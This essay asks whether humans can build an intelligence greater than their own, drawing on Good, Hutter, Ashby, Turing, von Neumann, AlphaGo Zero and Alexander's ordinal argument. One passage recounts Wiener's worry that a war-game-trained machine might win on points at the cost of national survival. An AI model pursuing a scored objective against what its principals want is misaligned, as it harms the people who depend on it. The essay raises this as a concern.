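# Could humans imagine a greater intelligence and be unable to build it?

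## What separates imagining a greater mind from building one?

A greater intelligence is a system that does better than the best humans across most intellectual tasks, from proving theorems to running a company. People formed the idea long before anyone could try to build one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave an early definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Whether humans can build such a machine is a separate question from whether they can define it. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have offered several reasons why humans might be unable to build one. Some reasons are based on logic or the amount of computation required, others on how poorly a mind may understand itself or how few new ideas a species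 may have.

People can name a goal while knowing almost nothing about how to reach it. A child can ask clearly for a pill that cures every disease without any idea of how to make one. Good was in much the same position. He could define his machine in a sentence, but he thought that designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He could only guess that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

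### Four abilities

Going from imagining a greater mind to building one takes four abilities that people tend to treat as one. People have to be able to describe the goal, specify a design or a procedure that would find one, carry out that specification with real materials in a reasonable time, and tell a working machine from a failed one. They can have any of these abilities without having the next.

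A clear description of something is no evidence that it could exist. Anyone can describe a wheel that turns forever and drives a mill without fuel, and inventors drew such perpetual motion machines for centuries. None of them could work, because they would violate the conservation of energy.

Humans can specify how to play chess perfectly, but nobody can carry out the specification. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that a perfect method is already known. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then works backwards, choosing at each turn the move with the best result that the opponent cannot prevent. This is an algorithm, a list of steps exact enough for a machine to follow, and a student could program it in an afternoon. But the program would never finish on any computer that humans could build.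 Hutter allows that the matter in the universe might just be enough for chess, though probably not for the board game Go. Charles Babbage faced the same gap between specifying and building when he designed a mechanical general-purpose computer in the nineteenth century and never completed it.

Hutter's own theory, AIXI, is a closer example. It is a mathematical formula for an agent that treats every computable world as a hypothesis, gives simpler worlds more weight, updates those weights as observations come in, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can earn more reward on average across all computable worlds, weighted by simplicity. In that sense humans have already specified a maximal intelligence. But AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no algorithm can work out its choices exactly, however long it runs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026),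 a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide a recipe for a modern engine. Approximations to AIXI exist and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for modest gains.

Builders could also succeed without knowing it. A student who copies a correct proof may be unable to tell it from a wrong one. Hutter imagines a more extreme case, a society of software minds that compress their information as tightly as possible. Perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a human watching from outside might see no sign of intelligence.

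Parents can make a human-level mind without being able to specify one, so the abilities do not have to arrive in order, either. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls reproduction the standard current method of creating human-level intelligence. He notes that it is not obviously "extendible", meaning easy for people to improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. Getting better at reproduction does not give anyone cleverer children. But the fact that reproduction works without a design for a mind leaves open whether some other procedure could reach above the human level.

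### Procedures that find a design

Such a procedure produced most current AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes their neural networks as layers of simple processing units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network receives a picture or a text as numbers, each layer transforms what it receives, and the last layer produces an answer. In a network that processes images, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to faces.

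Programmers choose how the units are arranged, but training sets the weights. The network produces an output for an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats. A leading model trains on billions or trillions of examples, and the first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a later stage, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics, for instance, a program can check the answer and give the reward.

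Humans write the algorithm, gather the data and choose the measure of error, but training produces the solution. According to Bengio and colleagues, the inner workings of the resulting models remain poorly understood. Lacking a theory of intelligence may therefore not stop a builder who has a workable measure of better and worse. But a weak measure becomes a serious problem, because training pushes a network toward whatever the measure rewards.

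Developers test the finished system with benchmarks. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a benchmark as a standardised, often numerical test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A typical one might contain a thousand chemistry questions and report the percentage that a system answers correctly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of such tests, lists their parts as tasks, datasets and a metric, all of which people choose. The test questions should stay separate from the training data, since a system trained on the questions may only be recalling the answers. Scores can mislead even when the questions were kept separate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test scores and usefulness in real work, and they call current systems' abilities "jagged" because a system may pass a very hard test and then fail at something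 basic.

### What would count as greater

Benchmarks make it easy to show that a machine beats humans at something, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it is more intelligent. Hutter notes that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, from their definition of superintelligence because each is superhuman in only one domain.

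Hutter prefers a definition that he developed with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also turned it into a formula, which assigns every agent $\pi$ a score between zero and one:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mu$ runs over all computable environments, $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. Simple environments have short programs and so count for more. AIXI has the highest possible score. Since the measure is incomputable, nobody can use it to grade a person or a machine exactly. It is still useful as a concept because it makes sense of a single scale on which other systems might score higher than humans. Hutter doubts that humans are already near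 the top, though he says he cannot rule it out.

Working definitions of superintelligence compare machines with people. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom distinguishes between minds that are only faster, groups whose combined performance is higher, and minds that are better in quality. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. Speed and intelligence are hard to separate in practice, since a faster mind does better on any task with a deadline.

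Critics have raised two objections to this family of definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that performance is "only as general as the task set", and that the party making the claim usually picks the tasks. This is a good reason to be wary of announcements and to ask for a wide range of tasks that the builders did not choose. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the deeper objection that human intelligence is not truly general, and so is a poor measure of generality. This seems right, but it matters little here, because the question is whether humans can build something that surpasses them, and the tasks humans care about are a reasonable basis for that comparison.

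A harder problem is that the human standard of comparison changes, because humans with textbooks and computers can do more than humans without them. Genewein and colleagues observe that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. They avoid this absurdity by limiting the humans to the technology of 2010. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with that technology. That standard is far above the best individual human, so a system could be a greater intelligence in the ordinary sense well before meeting it.

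### Good's argument and the step before it

Good is famous mainly for what he thought would happen after the first such machine. With the one premise that he left unstated filled in, his argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than any human can.
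4. Humans designed the machine.
5. So the machine can design one better than itself, and its successor can do the same in turn.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make. The repetition in step 5 relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the much-debated assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Step 4 matters more for human limits, because the argument assumes that humans have already built a machine more intelligent than themselves and doesn't show that they can. In his own reconstruction, Chalmers says the premise that greater-than-human AI will exist "needs independent support".

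Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing, which many researchers doubt. It could instead use a narrower capacity, such as programming ability, provided that better programmers can make still better ones and that programming ability goes along with other abilities people care about. The first step would still require that humans be able to create a system that programs better than they do.

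Good had suggested a route to that step in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. The main problem, then, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. Engineers could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it for a better design. The weak point is the assumption that what took evolution longest will also be hardest for engineers, which Good gave no separate reason to believe.

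He was also less certain than his reputation suggests. In the same essay he admitted that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", leaving people with useful but uninspired machines, though he thought there was probably no such ceiling. He guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, but by 1965 he had retreated to "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one, which is evidence against his estimate of the difficulty but very little evidence about whether such a machine is possible.

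### Kinds of limit

If there is a limit on the intelligence humans can build, it matters a great deal whether that limit is one of principle or practice. No amount of time, effort or resources would remove a limit in principle, whereas more time, money, people, tools or ideas would overcome a practical one.

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that apply in principle to any intelligence. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. These limits would block the first step only if they happened to fall at about the human level, and there is no obvious reason they should. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the upper bound. Sotala makes a similar point about forecasting. Small measurement errors grow until long-range prediction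 fails, but this does not mean that humans are close to the limits of prediction.

The more troubling possibility is what Chalmers calls "failure of takeoff". Greater minds could exist, and some other kind of builder might be able to make them, but humans happen to fall below the threshold for doing so. Chalmers finds this fairly implausible but grants that he has no decisive argument against it.

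Some practical limits are nearly as final as limits in principle. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when a computer could solve it in principle, but the time required grows too quickly with the problem's size to be practical. Perfect chess is out of reach for roughly this reason, but Deep Blue beat the world champion without playing perfectly. So even if humans cannot build an ideal mind, they might still be able to build one greater than their own.

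A practical limit can also be temporary. Good suggested, for example, that the ceiling on machines might last only until specially bred human geniuses worked on the problem. Other obstacles might last forever without being limits on ability. Chalmers sets apart disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention, any of which could stop a species from building a greater mind even if it were able to. He concedes that a shortage of resources could count either as a missing ability or as bad luck.

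Finally, a limit may apply to one person but not to the species. No individual could make a modern computer chip starting from sand, but thousands of people with the right machines do it routinely. The relevant builder is a scaffolded mind, meaning a mind together with its writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and colleagues. Even if no human brain could hold the complete design of a greater intelligence, people might still be able to build one, just as they build airliners whose complete design no single person holds in their head.

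## Can a machine be more capable than its maker?

An old argument holds that a maker cannot give what the maker lacks, so humans cannot build a machine more intelligent than themselves. René Descartes stated a general principle of this kind in his *Meditations* of 1641: the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. He used it to argue that God exists. He had an idea of an infinitely perfect being, reasoned that a finite mind could not have produced that idea alone, and concluded that such a being must have given it to him. If he was right, humans could not imagine a perfect mind unaided, let alone build one.

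The principle probably doesn't cover skill. Descartes used "reality" as a technical term, roughly for how independently something exists, so a stone has more reality than its colour does. Even if the principle did cover skill, it would apply to total causes, and a maker is only part of the total cause of what a machine can do. Coaches often train runners who are faster than they are. The total cause of a runner's speed includes the runner's own legs and years of practice, so the coach's speed doesn't limit the runner's.

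The English mathematician Ada Lovelace made a more specific claim in 1842, in a memoir on the Analytical Engine, Babbage's unfinished computer. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He pointed out that the Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, it could have imitated any other digital machine, so if any digital machine could originate something, the Engine could too. Turing thought Lovelace had seen no evidence to suggest this.

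Turing added that machines often surprised him. Surprise alone proves little, since a faulty machine is surprising too, but Turing explained it by pointing out that knowing a fact doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from it. People tend to assume it does, and Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this mistake. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its reply to a new number by studying its earlier answers. Similarly, people who know the rules of chess perfectly have argued for centuries about the best first move.

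So a person can give a machine instructions without knowing what it will do. It is harder to say whether the machine can do anything better than that person.

### Ashby's chess player

In a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took up the harder question of whether a machine could develop better judgement than its designer. He set aside machines that win only because they calculate further ahead. Ashby was an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and he also made his argument at one of the field's Macy conferences that year.

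Ashby compared the designer to a father who plays poor chess and wants his son to play well. The obvious course is for the father to teach the son his own rules for choosing moves, and that is the course that fails. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The designer's rules express the designer's judgement of which moves are good.
2. A mediocre player misjudges some of the best moves. Someone whose rule is never to give up a queen for a pawn will miss the rare position where doing so forces a win. A machine that obeys the rule will miss it too.
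3. The machine therefore needs moves from a source that the designer's judgement does not filter. Ashby proposed random variation, which sooner or later produces every move, good and bad.
4. The machine plays many games, keeps the ways of playing that win and drops the ones that lose.
5. In time it keeps some ways of playing that the designer would have rejected, and it can outplay the designer.

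The idea that a chess machine might beat its programmer was already circulating. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) that this might well happen, though the designer could easily weaken the machine's play. Ashby added an explanation of where the extra skill would come from. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a collection of his essays, restates his conclusion that the true designer of such a machine is the person who designed it and the environment that sends it information, taken together. Descartes could have accepted that, since the two together make up the total cause.

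### Did randomness do any of the work?

Two engineers at the conference objected. Julian Bigelow, who had helped von Neumann build a computer at Princeton, said that randomness adds no information. Jerome Wiesner of MIT said that trying the possibilities systematically would work just as well.

Randomness does not by itself make a machine better at chess. A table of random numbers contains nothing about the game, and a machine that moved at random without registering who won would play no better after a million games. Randomness isn't needed to generate good ways of playing either, since a complete list of ways of playing, in any fixed order, would include them.

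Turing had compared the two kinds of search using the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, then 52 and so on, or guess at random. He preferred random search for learning machines because a systematic search may start in a huge region with no solutions, and because a random search needs no record of what it has tried. But the systematic method is better for his own puzzle, since it reaches the only answer, 81, on the 31st try, while random guessing with repeats would take 149 tries on average. Random search makes more sense when there are many solutions, and Turing thought there were probably very many ways of behaving that would satisfy a teacher. Later practice also supports Wiesner, since ordinary computers generate their "random" numbers from a fixed formula and learning programs work well with them.

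Ashby's argument holds with a small correction to its third step, which should allow moves from any source that the designer's judgement does not filter. Feedback from the game matters more than the source of the moves, because it shows which moves the designer would have wrongly rejected.

A machine can be more capable than its designer without containing any information that the designer did not supply, because working out the consequences of that information is a large part of being capable. Bigelow could have pressed his point further by considering a machine that learns chess only by playing against itself. Every result then follows from the rules, which the designer supplied, so the machine has gained no new information in Shannon's sense. That is correct, but it is no objection to Ashby, and treating it as one repeats the mistake that Turing had described. By the same reasoning, nobody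 could learn anything by doing mathematics, because every theorem follows from axioms that the mathematician already had.

### Selection in bits

Ashby gave a more general version of the argument in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He saw little point in waiting for a genius to solve the hardest problems, since intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. People had overcome the limits of their muscles by learning to control other sources of power, not by breeding stronger slaves. A workman whose muscles could provide a tenth of a horsepower now had a thousand available. Ashby wrote that amplifying thought by the same ratio would give a person an IQ of a million. That figure is meaningless, since IQ scores only rank people against one another, but the comparison with engines led him to a serious idea.

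Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting an answer from the possibilities, and that producing the possibilities is easy. He calculated that if one reads the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as a code, every cubic centimetre of air spells out the equation $\cos^2 x + \sin^2 x = 1$ more than a hundred thousand times a second, along with a vast number of false equations. He admired a genius's ability to reject the false ones.

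He measured selection in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one item out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. For one candidate in a million:

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$$

A six-digit combination lock has a million possible codes, so identifying the right one takes about 20 bits of information. How much work that takes depends on the available tests. On an ordinary lock, each wrong guess rules out only one code, so a thief may need up to a million tries. If the lock clicked whenever a single digit was right, the thief could find each digit separately, in at most 60 tries overall. If someone who knew the code answered questions such as "is it above 500,000?", the thief could rule out half the remaining codes with each answer and find the code in 20 questions.

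The thief makes a 20-bit selection in all three cases, but learns much more per test in some than in others. The first try on the ordinary lock will almost certainly fail, so it yields only about 0.00002 bits on average. A test with two outcomes yields a full bit only when both are equally likely. Ashby used this to find the minimum number of tests for any such search, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to write down the solution.

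His own example was a problem with a thousand components, each of which could take a hundred values. Here it is beside the lock:

| Problem | Whole candidates, one by one | Each component separately | Half of the candidates discarded by each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | up to 1,000,000 tests | up to 60 | 20 |
| 1,000 components with 100 values each | up to $10^{2000}$ tests | up to 100,000 | about 6,644 |

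At one test a second, the one-by-one search for the larger problem would take roughly $10^{1993}$ years. A machine that ran a million tests every microsecond would still take $10^{1981}$ years. Settling the components separately would take a little over a day, even at one test a second. So for problems of this size, the structure of the problem and the quality of the tests matter far more than the speed of the machine.

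### How selection amplifies

Amplification requires two stages of selection. Ashby imagined that he needed a plumber, knew only two, Brown and Green, and chose Green, which is a 1-bit selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. Similarly, an engineer who chooses one of eight possible goals makes a 3-bit selection. A machine that then finds the one candidate in a million that meets the goal makes a 20-bit selection. The engineer doesn't need to know which candidate meets the goal, because the machine's tests identify it.

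Ashby compared the process to a stoker who keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal into a furnace. The stoker creates no energy, but a little work with a shovel releases the much larger amount stored in the coal.

Ashby had already built a simple example, the Homeostat. Its four boxes of components acted on one another, and each had a needle. Whenever the needles strayed from their central positions, the machine changed its own internal settings, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until all four were stable again. Ashby chose the goal but had not foreseen in detail which settings the machine would find.

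But the telephone example also shows that a count of bits has little to do with intelligence, since nobody would call the secretary fifteen times as clever as the employer. Ashby established that a machine can select from a wider range than its designer did. Building a machine that can do this on hard problems in a reasonable time would be a much bigger achievement, and he spent the second half of the essay on whether a machine could be fast enough.

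He first estimated that looking two moves ahead for each side, on a board with ten pieces a side and about six moves for each piece, would involve some $6^{40}$ possibilities. Checking them at a million a second would take nearly a billion billion years. But he argued that this was only an upper bound. A searcher can work on a model instead of the real thing, as the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams did when they located Neptune by calculation. Past experience rules out whole groups of possibilities. And where small changes in a design cause small changes in the result, a few samples show which direction to search.

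Chess mostly lacks that last property, because moving a rook by one square can turn a winning position into a losing one. Ashby therefore warned that chess was a misleading test for mechanical brains, and he aimed his method at social and economic problems. He imagined asking a machine how to organise society so that there were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. Machines have since mastered chess, but nobody has built his economic problem-solver. I think the most likely reason is that economic solutions are much harder to test, since no one can rerun an economy the way a computer can play millions of games of chess.

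A second reason is that everyone can tell when a game of chess is over and who has won. The essay *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, which discusses Ashby's idea, sets the condition that designers must be able to recognise a solution when they see one. A beginner can recognise checkmate, but a society could meet all three of Ashby's targets and still be a terrible place to live, for example because people were too frightened to report crimes.

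### Checkers and Go

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program, after only 8 or 10 hours of machine play. He gave the computer the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features that might matter in a position. He did not specify how much each feature should count, or whether it was good or bad.

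The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, described how such programs worked. The machine scores each possible move by adding up the weighted features. From time to time it stops playing and uses the record of past games to calculate which weights would have best separated wins from losses, then resumes play with those weights. Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that the machine needed 10 to 20 hours to surpass its programmer. He cited these machines as evidence against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

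The result refutes that belief, but the program was modest. Beating Samuel was much easier than beating the best human players. A person supplied the features, so the machine could reweigh human ideas about checkers but had few ways to go beyond them. Wiener also noted that the machines were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because they mostly used the same strategy at every stage of the game.

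AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go without human games or hand-designed features. Its designers gave it the rules, including how to score a finished game, and it began by playing at random. Its neural network took a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. At every turn, a search program used these outputs to explore likely continuations, and it usually chose better moves than the network alone would have. After each game, training moved the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guided the next round of searches.

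After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. A larger version trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against leading professionals. During training, the program rediscovered opening patterns that people had developed over centuries, then later abandoned some of them for others. This is Ashby's second step in practice, since a program that had to follow the experts' rules could not have abandoned their patterns.

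Because the game had a clear winning condition, a short program could count the score, and the designers could reward good play without being able to recognise a good move. Self-play also kept the two sides evenly matched, so each result gave close to a full bit of information. A beginner who played only champions would lose every time and learn almost nothing from the results.

Turing pointed out that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments can get no more bits of information from the teacher than the number of rewards and punishments. By his reckoning, 4.9 million wins and losses could give AlphaGo Zero at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes. The search provided a much richer signal because it found a better choice at every move of every game. This was possible because the rules of Go let a computer simulate the future exactly.

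Few other goals have exact rules and an indisputable score. Wiener worried about a machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Developers can reward general AI systems for correct mathematics, as they can for winning a game, but no simple rule can score performance on most intellectual tasks. Samuel's program and AlphaGo Zero show that makers can build machines more capable than themselves at a task they know how to score, but a greater intelligence would need much more than skill at such tasks.

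### Von Neumann's threshold

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann asked what happens when machines make machines. A car factory, for example, is far more complicated than a car. If every maker had to be more complicated than its product, a line of machines building machines would get simpler with each generation until it died out. Living things are an exception, since they reproduce and some of their descendants have become far more complex than their ancestors.

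Von Neumann explained the difference with a complexity threshold. Machines below it can build only simpler machines, while machines above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, stresses that von Neumann was not just trying to get a machine to copy itself. Crystals do something like that already, without ever growing more complex. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he looked for the logical requirements of a machine whose descendants could improve. His design has four parts:

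- A constructor, $A$, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine.
- A copier, $B$, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- A controller, $C$, operates the other two and moves the descriptions around.
- A stored description, $\Phi(A+B+C)$, specifies the first three parts.

To reproduce the machine, the controller first has the copier duplicate the description. It passes one copy to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then gives another copy to the new machine, so that it can reproduce too, and keeps one so that the parent can reproduce again.

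The copier solves an old puzzle about self-description, which is that a complete blueprint of the machine would seem to need a blueprint of the blueprint, and so on without end. Von Neumann's description can leave itself out because the constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it as a string of symbols. Cells use their DNA in both ways, building proteins from it and copying it for their offspring, although von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew its structure. The copier duplicates the description without any understanding of it, so the scheme does not conflict with a later theorem by the mathematician Samuel Alexander about makers that know a great deal about what their creations know.

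Now add a part, $D$, that does some other job, such as arithmetic. If an error changes $D$ to $D'$ in the stored description, the next generation comes out as follows:

$$(A+B+C+D)+\Phi(A+B+C+D') \;\to\; (A+B+C+D')+\Phi(A+B+C+D')$$

The parent still has the old part, but the child has the new one and carries the changed description, so its own children will inherit the change. Damage to the parent's body is not passed on this way. If $D'$ can do more than $D$, the child is more capable than the parent, and this can happen again in later generations.

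Removing one part of the machine shows why simpler makers produce things less capable than themselves. Without a copier, the machine could still use its description to build a child, but the child would have no description of its own and could build nothing. A press that stamps out car doors is even more limited, because a car door could not make anything even with a description.

Von Neumann worked out one version of a self-reproducing machine in full, as a pattern on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on such machines, the machine and its description would have filled about 200,000 squares. No computer of the time could run it, and the first implementation, somewhat simplified, did not appear until 1995. The design also ignored fuel and repairs, so it proves that such machines are logically possible but not that a physical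 one can be built.

### The generation-rank theorem

Robotics researchers later proved a theorem about the threshold. They assigned each machine a generation rank and showed that in most cases the rank falls strictly and irreversibly from parent to descendant. They also proved that a line of machines can avoid this decline if and only if its first machine's rank meets a certain threshold. From this they derived the minimum information needed to specify such a machine and the minimum length of its description in a given language.

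Rank can be thought of as the number of further generations a machine's line can last. Suppose the longest line a machine can start lasts five generations. Its child can then start a line of at most four, because a child with five would give the parent six. Rank keeps falling with each generation until it reaches zero. Only a machine whose line can continue forever avoids this decline.

The researchers applied the theory to a simulated robot arm with two joints that assembles another arm by picking up its components and placing them. Each arm is slightly inaccurate, and an arm with misplaced parts is even less accurate, so the errors can grow until some generation fails to produce a working arm. When the researchers let the arm sense and correct its errors, the decline stopped. Feedback matters here as it did in Ashby's chess example, but it only preserves an ability that the parent already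 had.

### Does complexity tell us anything about intelligence?

The theorem concerns the ability to keep reproducing, which is very different from intelligence. Bacteria are well above the threshold but cannot play checkers. AlphaGo Zero cannot reproduce, yet it plays Go better than any of the people who made it. A maker can therefore produce something more capable than itself even if neither is the kind of machine von Neumann described.

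The length of a machine's description is also a poor guide to its capability. A long table of random numbers can do nothing, yet it needs a long description because no shorter one would reproduce it. The length also depends on the choice of parts. Rocha notes that simple parts require complicated descriptions, while parts that already do a lot allow shorter ones. Genes, for example, specify only the order of a protein's building blocks, and the physical behaviour of the chain determines how it folds. Von Neumann warned that a theorist who chose parts that were too large or too small would lose sight of the problem.

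His scheme also contains nothing that would make $D'$ better than $D$. A random change to a description is much more likely to break something than to improve it. For the line to become more capable, something has to test the variants and keep the good ones, so the scheme again needs selection, with all the time and resources that requires. Natural selection did this for living things over billions of years.

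Von Neumann showed that makers do not always have to be more complex than what they make, so the supposed law behind the car factory example is false. This removes one limit in principle, but takeoff could still fail in the way Chalmers described, because a threshold for building greater minds would concern inventive ability rather than complexity.

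## Does logic stop a mind from designing a more intelligent one?

A designer who understands everything about a machine may be in a worse position than von Neumann's copier, which duplicates a description without understanding it. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) proved that an idealised agent must be more intelligent than any other agent whose code it knows and whose knowledge it knows to be true. Designers usually know the code of what they build and want it to believe only true things. If the theorem applied to humans, as it seems to, they could not design a greater intelligence even in principle.

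The theorem relies on an unusual measure of intelligence, which is roughly how far an agent can count past infinity.

### Counting past infinity

Ordinals extend the counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers comes $\omega$ (omega), the first infinite ordinal, followed by $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and so on. After all of those comes $\omega\cdot 2$, and there is no last ordinal. Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs that print other programs:

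- `End` stops without printing anything. It stands for 0.
- `Print('End')` prints the program for 0 and stops. It stands for 1.
- `Print('Print('End')')` prints the program for 1 and stops. It stands for 2.

A program stands for an ordinal only if every program it prints does too. Its ordinal is then the smallest one greater than all of theirs. A program that prints itself doesn't stand for an ordinal, because its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

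Someone could keep adding print commands forever without getting past the finite numbers. The way past them is to notice the pattern and write one program that carries it on:

```
Let X = 'End'
While(True) { Print(X); Let X = "Print('" + X + "')" }
```

This program prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, so it stands for $\omega$, the smallest ordinal greater than every finite number. A program that prints this one stands for $\omega+1$. Running the same loop from the program for $\omega$ gives $\omega\cdot 2$, and a program that writes such loops automatically gives $\omega^2$. The ordinal $\epsilon_0$, the smallest for which $\omega^{\epsilon_0}=\epsilon_0$, is much further up. Alexander conjectures that each escape from an old pattern takes strictly more intelligence than the escapes before it.

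The ordinals that programs can represent in this way are the computable ordinals. No program can print all the qualifying programs and nothing else. Such a program would itself qualify and have to print itself, which is impossible for the reason just given. Any agent that works like a computer therefore has a limit on the ordinals it can reach, and Alexander uses that limit as the agent's level of intelligence.

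### Total endorsement

Alexander's agents only state facts. He imagines shutting each one in an empty room and ordering it to spend eternity listing what it knows. The agent knows only truths, it knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, and a computer could produce its list.

An agent recognises a program if it knows that the program stands for an ordinal. The agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it recognises a program. An agent that recognises only the programs for 0, 1 and 2 has level 3. An agent that recognises a program for every finite number, but none for $\omega$ or beyond, has level $\omega$.

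Now take two agents, $A$ and $B$. Alexander says that $A$ totally endorses $B$ if $A$ knows $B$'s code and also knows that everything $B$ knows is true. He assumes that $A$ knows one basic rule about ordinals, which is that a program stands for an ordinal if everything it prints does. His proof then makes three claims:

1. $A$ knows of a program, $P$, whose outputs all stand for ordinals. Since $A$ knows $B$'s code, it can write $P$ to print exactly the programs that $B$ recognises. Since $A$ also knows that $B$ is never wrong, it knows that all of them really do stand for ordinals.
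2. $A$ knows that if everything $P$ prints stands for an ordinal, then $P$ does too. This is the basic rule applied to $P$.
3. $A$ therefore knows that $P$ stands for an ordinal.

The ordinal for $P$ is the smallest one greater than all of those that $B$ recognises, which is exactly $B$'s level. Since $A$ recognises $P$, its own level must be higher still. Writing $|P|$ for the ordinal of the program and $\|A\|$ for the level of an agent:

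$$\|A\| > |P| = \|B\|$$

For example, suppose $B$ recognises the program for each finite number and no other programs. Then $P$ prints the same programs as the endless loop above and stands for $\omega$. $B$ has level $\omega$, while $A$ recognises a program for $\omega$ and so has a level of at least $\omega+1$.

It makes no difference if $B$ is too large or too slow for $A$ to run. Alexander (2020) points out in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* that $A$ can paste $B$'s code into a general program for simulating agents and reason about the result without running it.

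The logician William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that an agent of this kind cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. In Alexander's terms, no agent can totally endorse itself. The newer theorem quickly shows why, since an agent that did would have to be more intelligent than itself. An agent that knows its own code can still print a copy of itself, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful.

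### From agents to designers

Alexander's main target was the intelligence explosion. If one machine designs another, he argued, the designer presumably knows the new machine's code. If it wants the new machine to be highly intelligent, it should also design that machine not to believe mathematical falsehoods. The designer then totally endorses the new machine, so the designer must be the more intelligent of the two. Alexander concluded that an explosion was not inevitable, though he didn't claim to have ruled it out. None of the three claims depends on what the designer is made of, so the same reasoning would apply to an idealised human designer.

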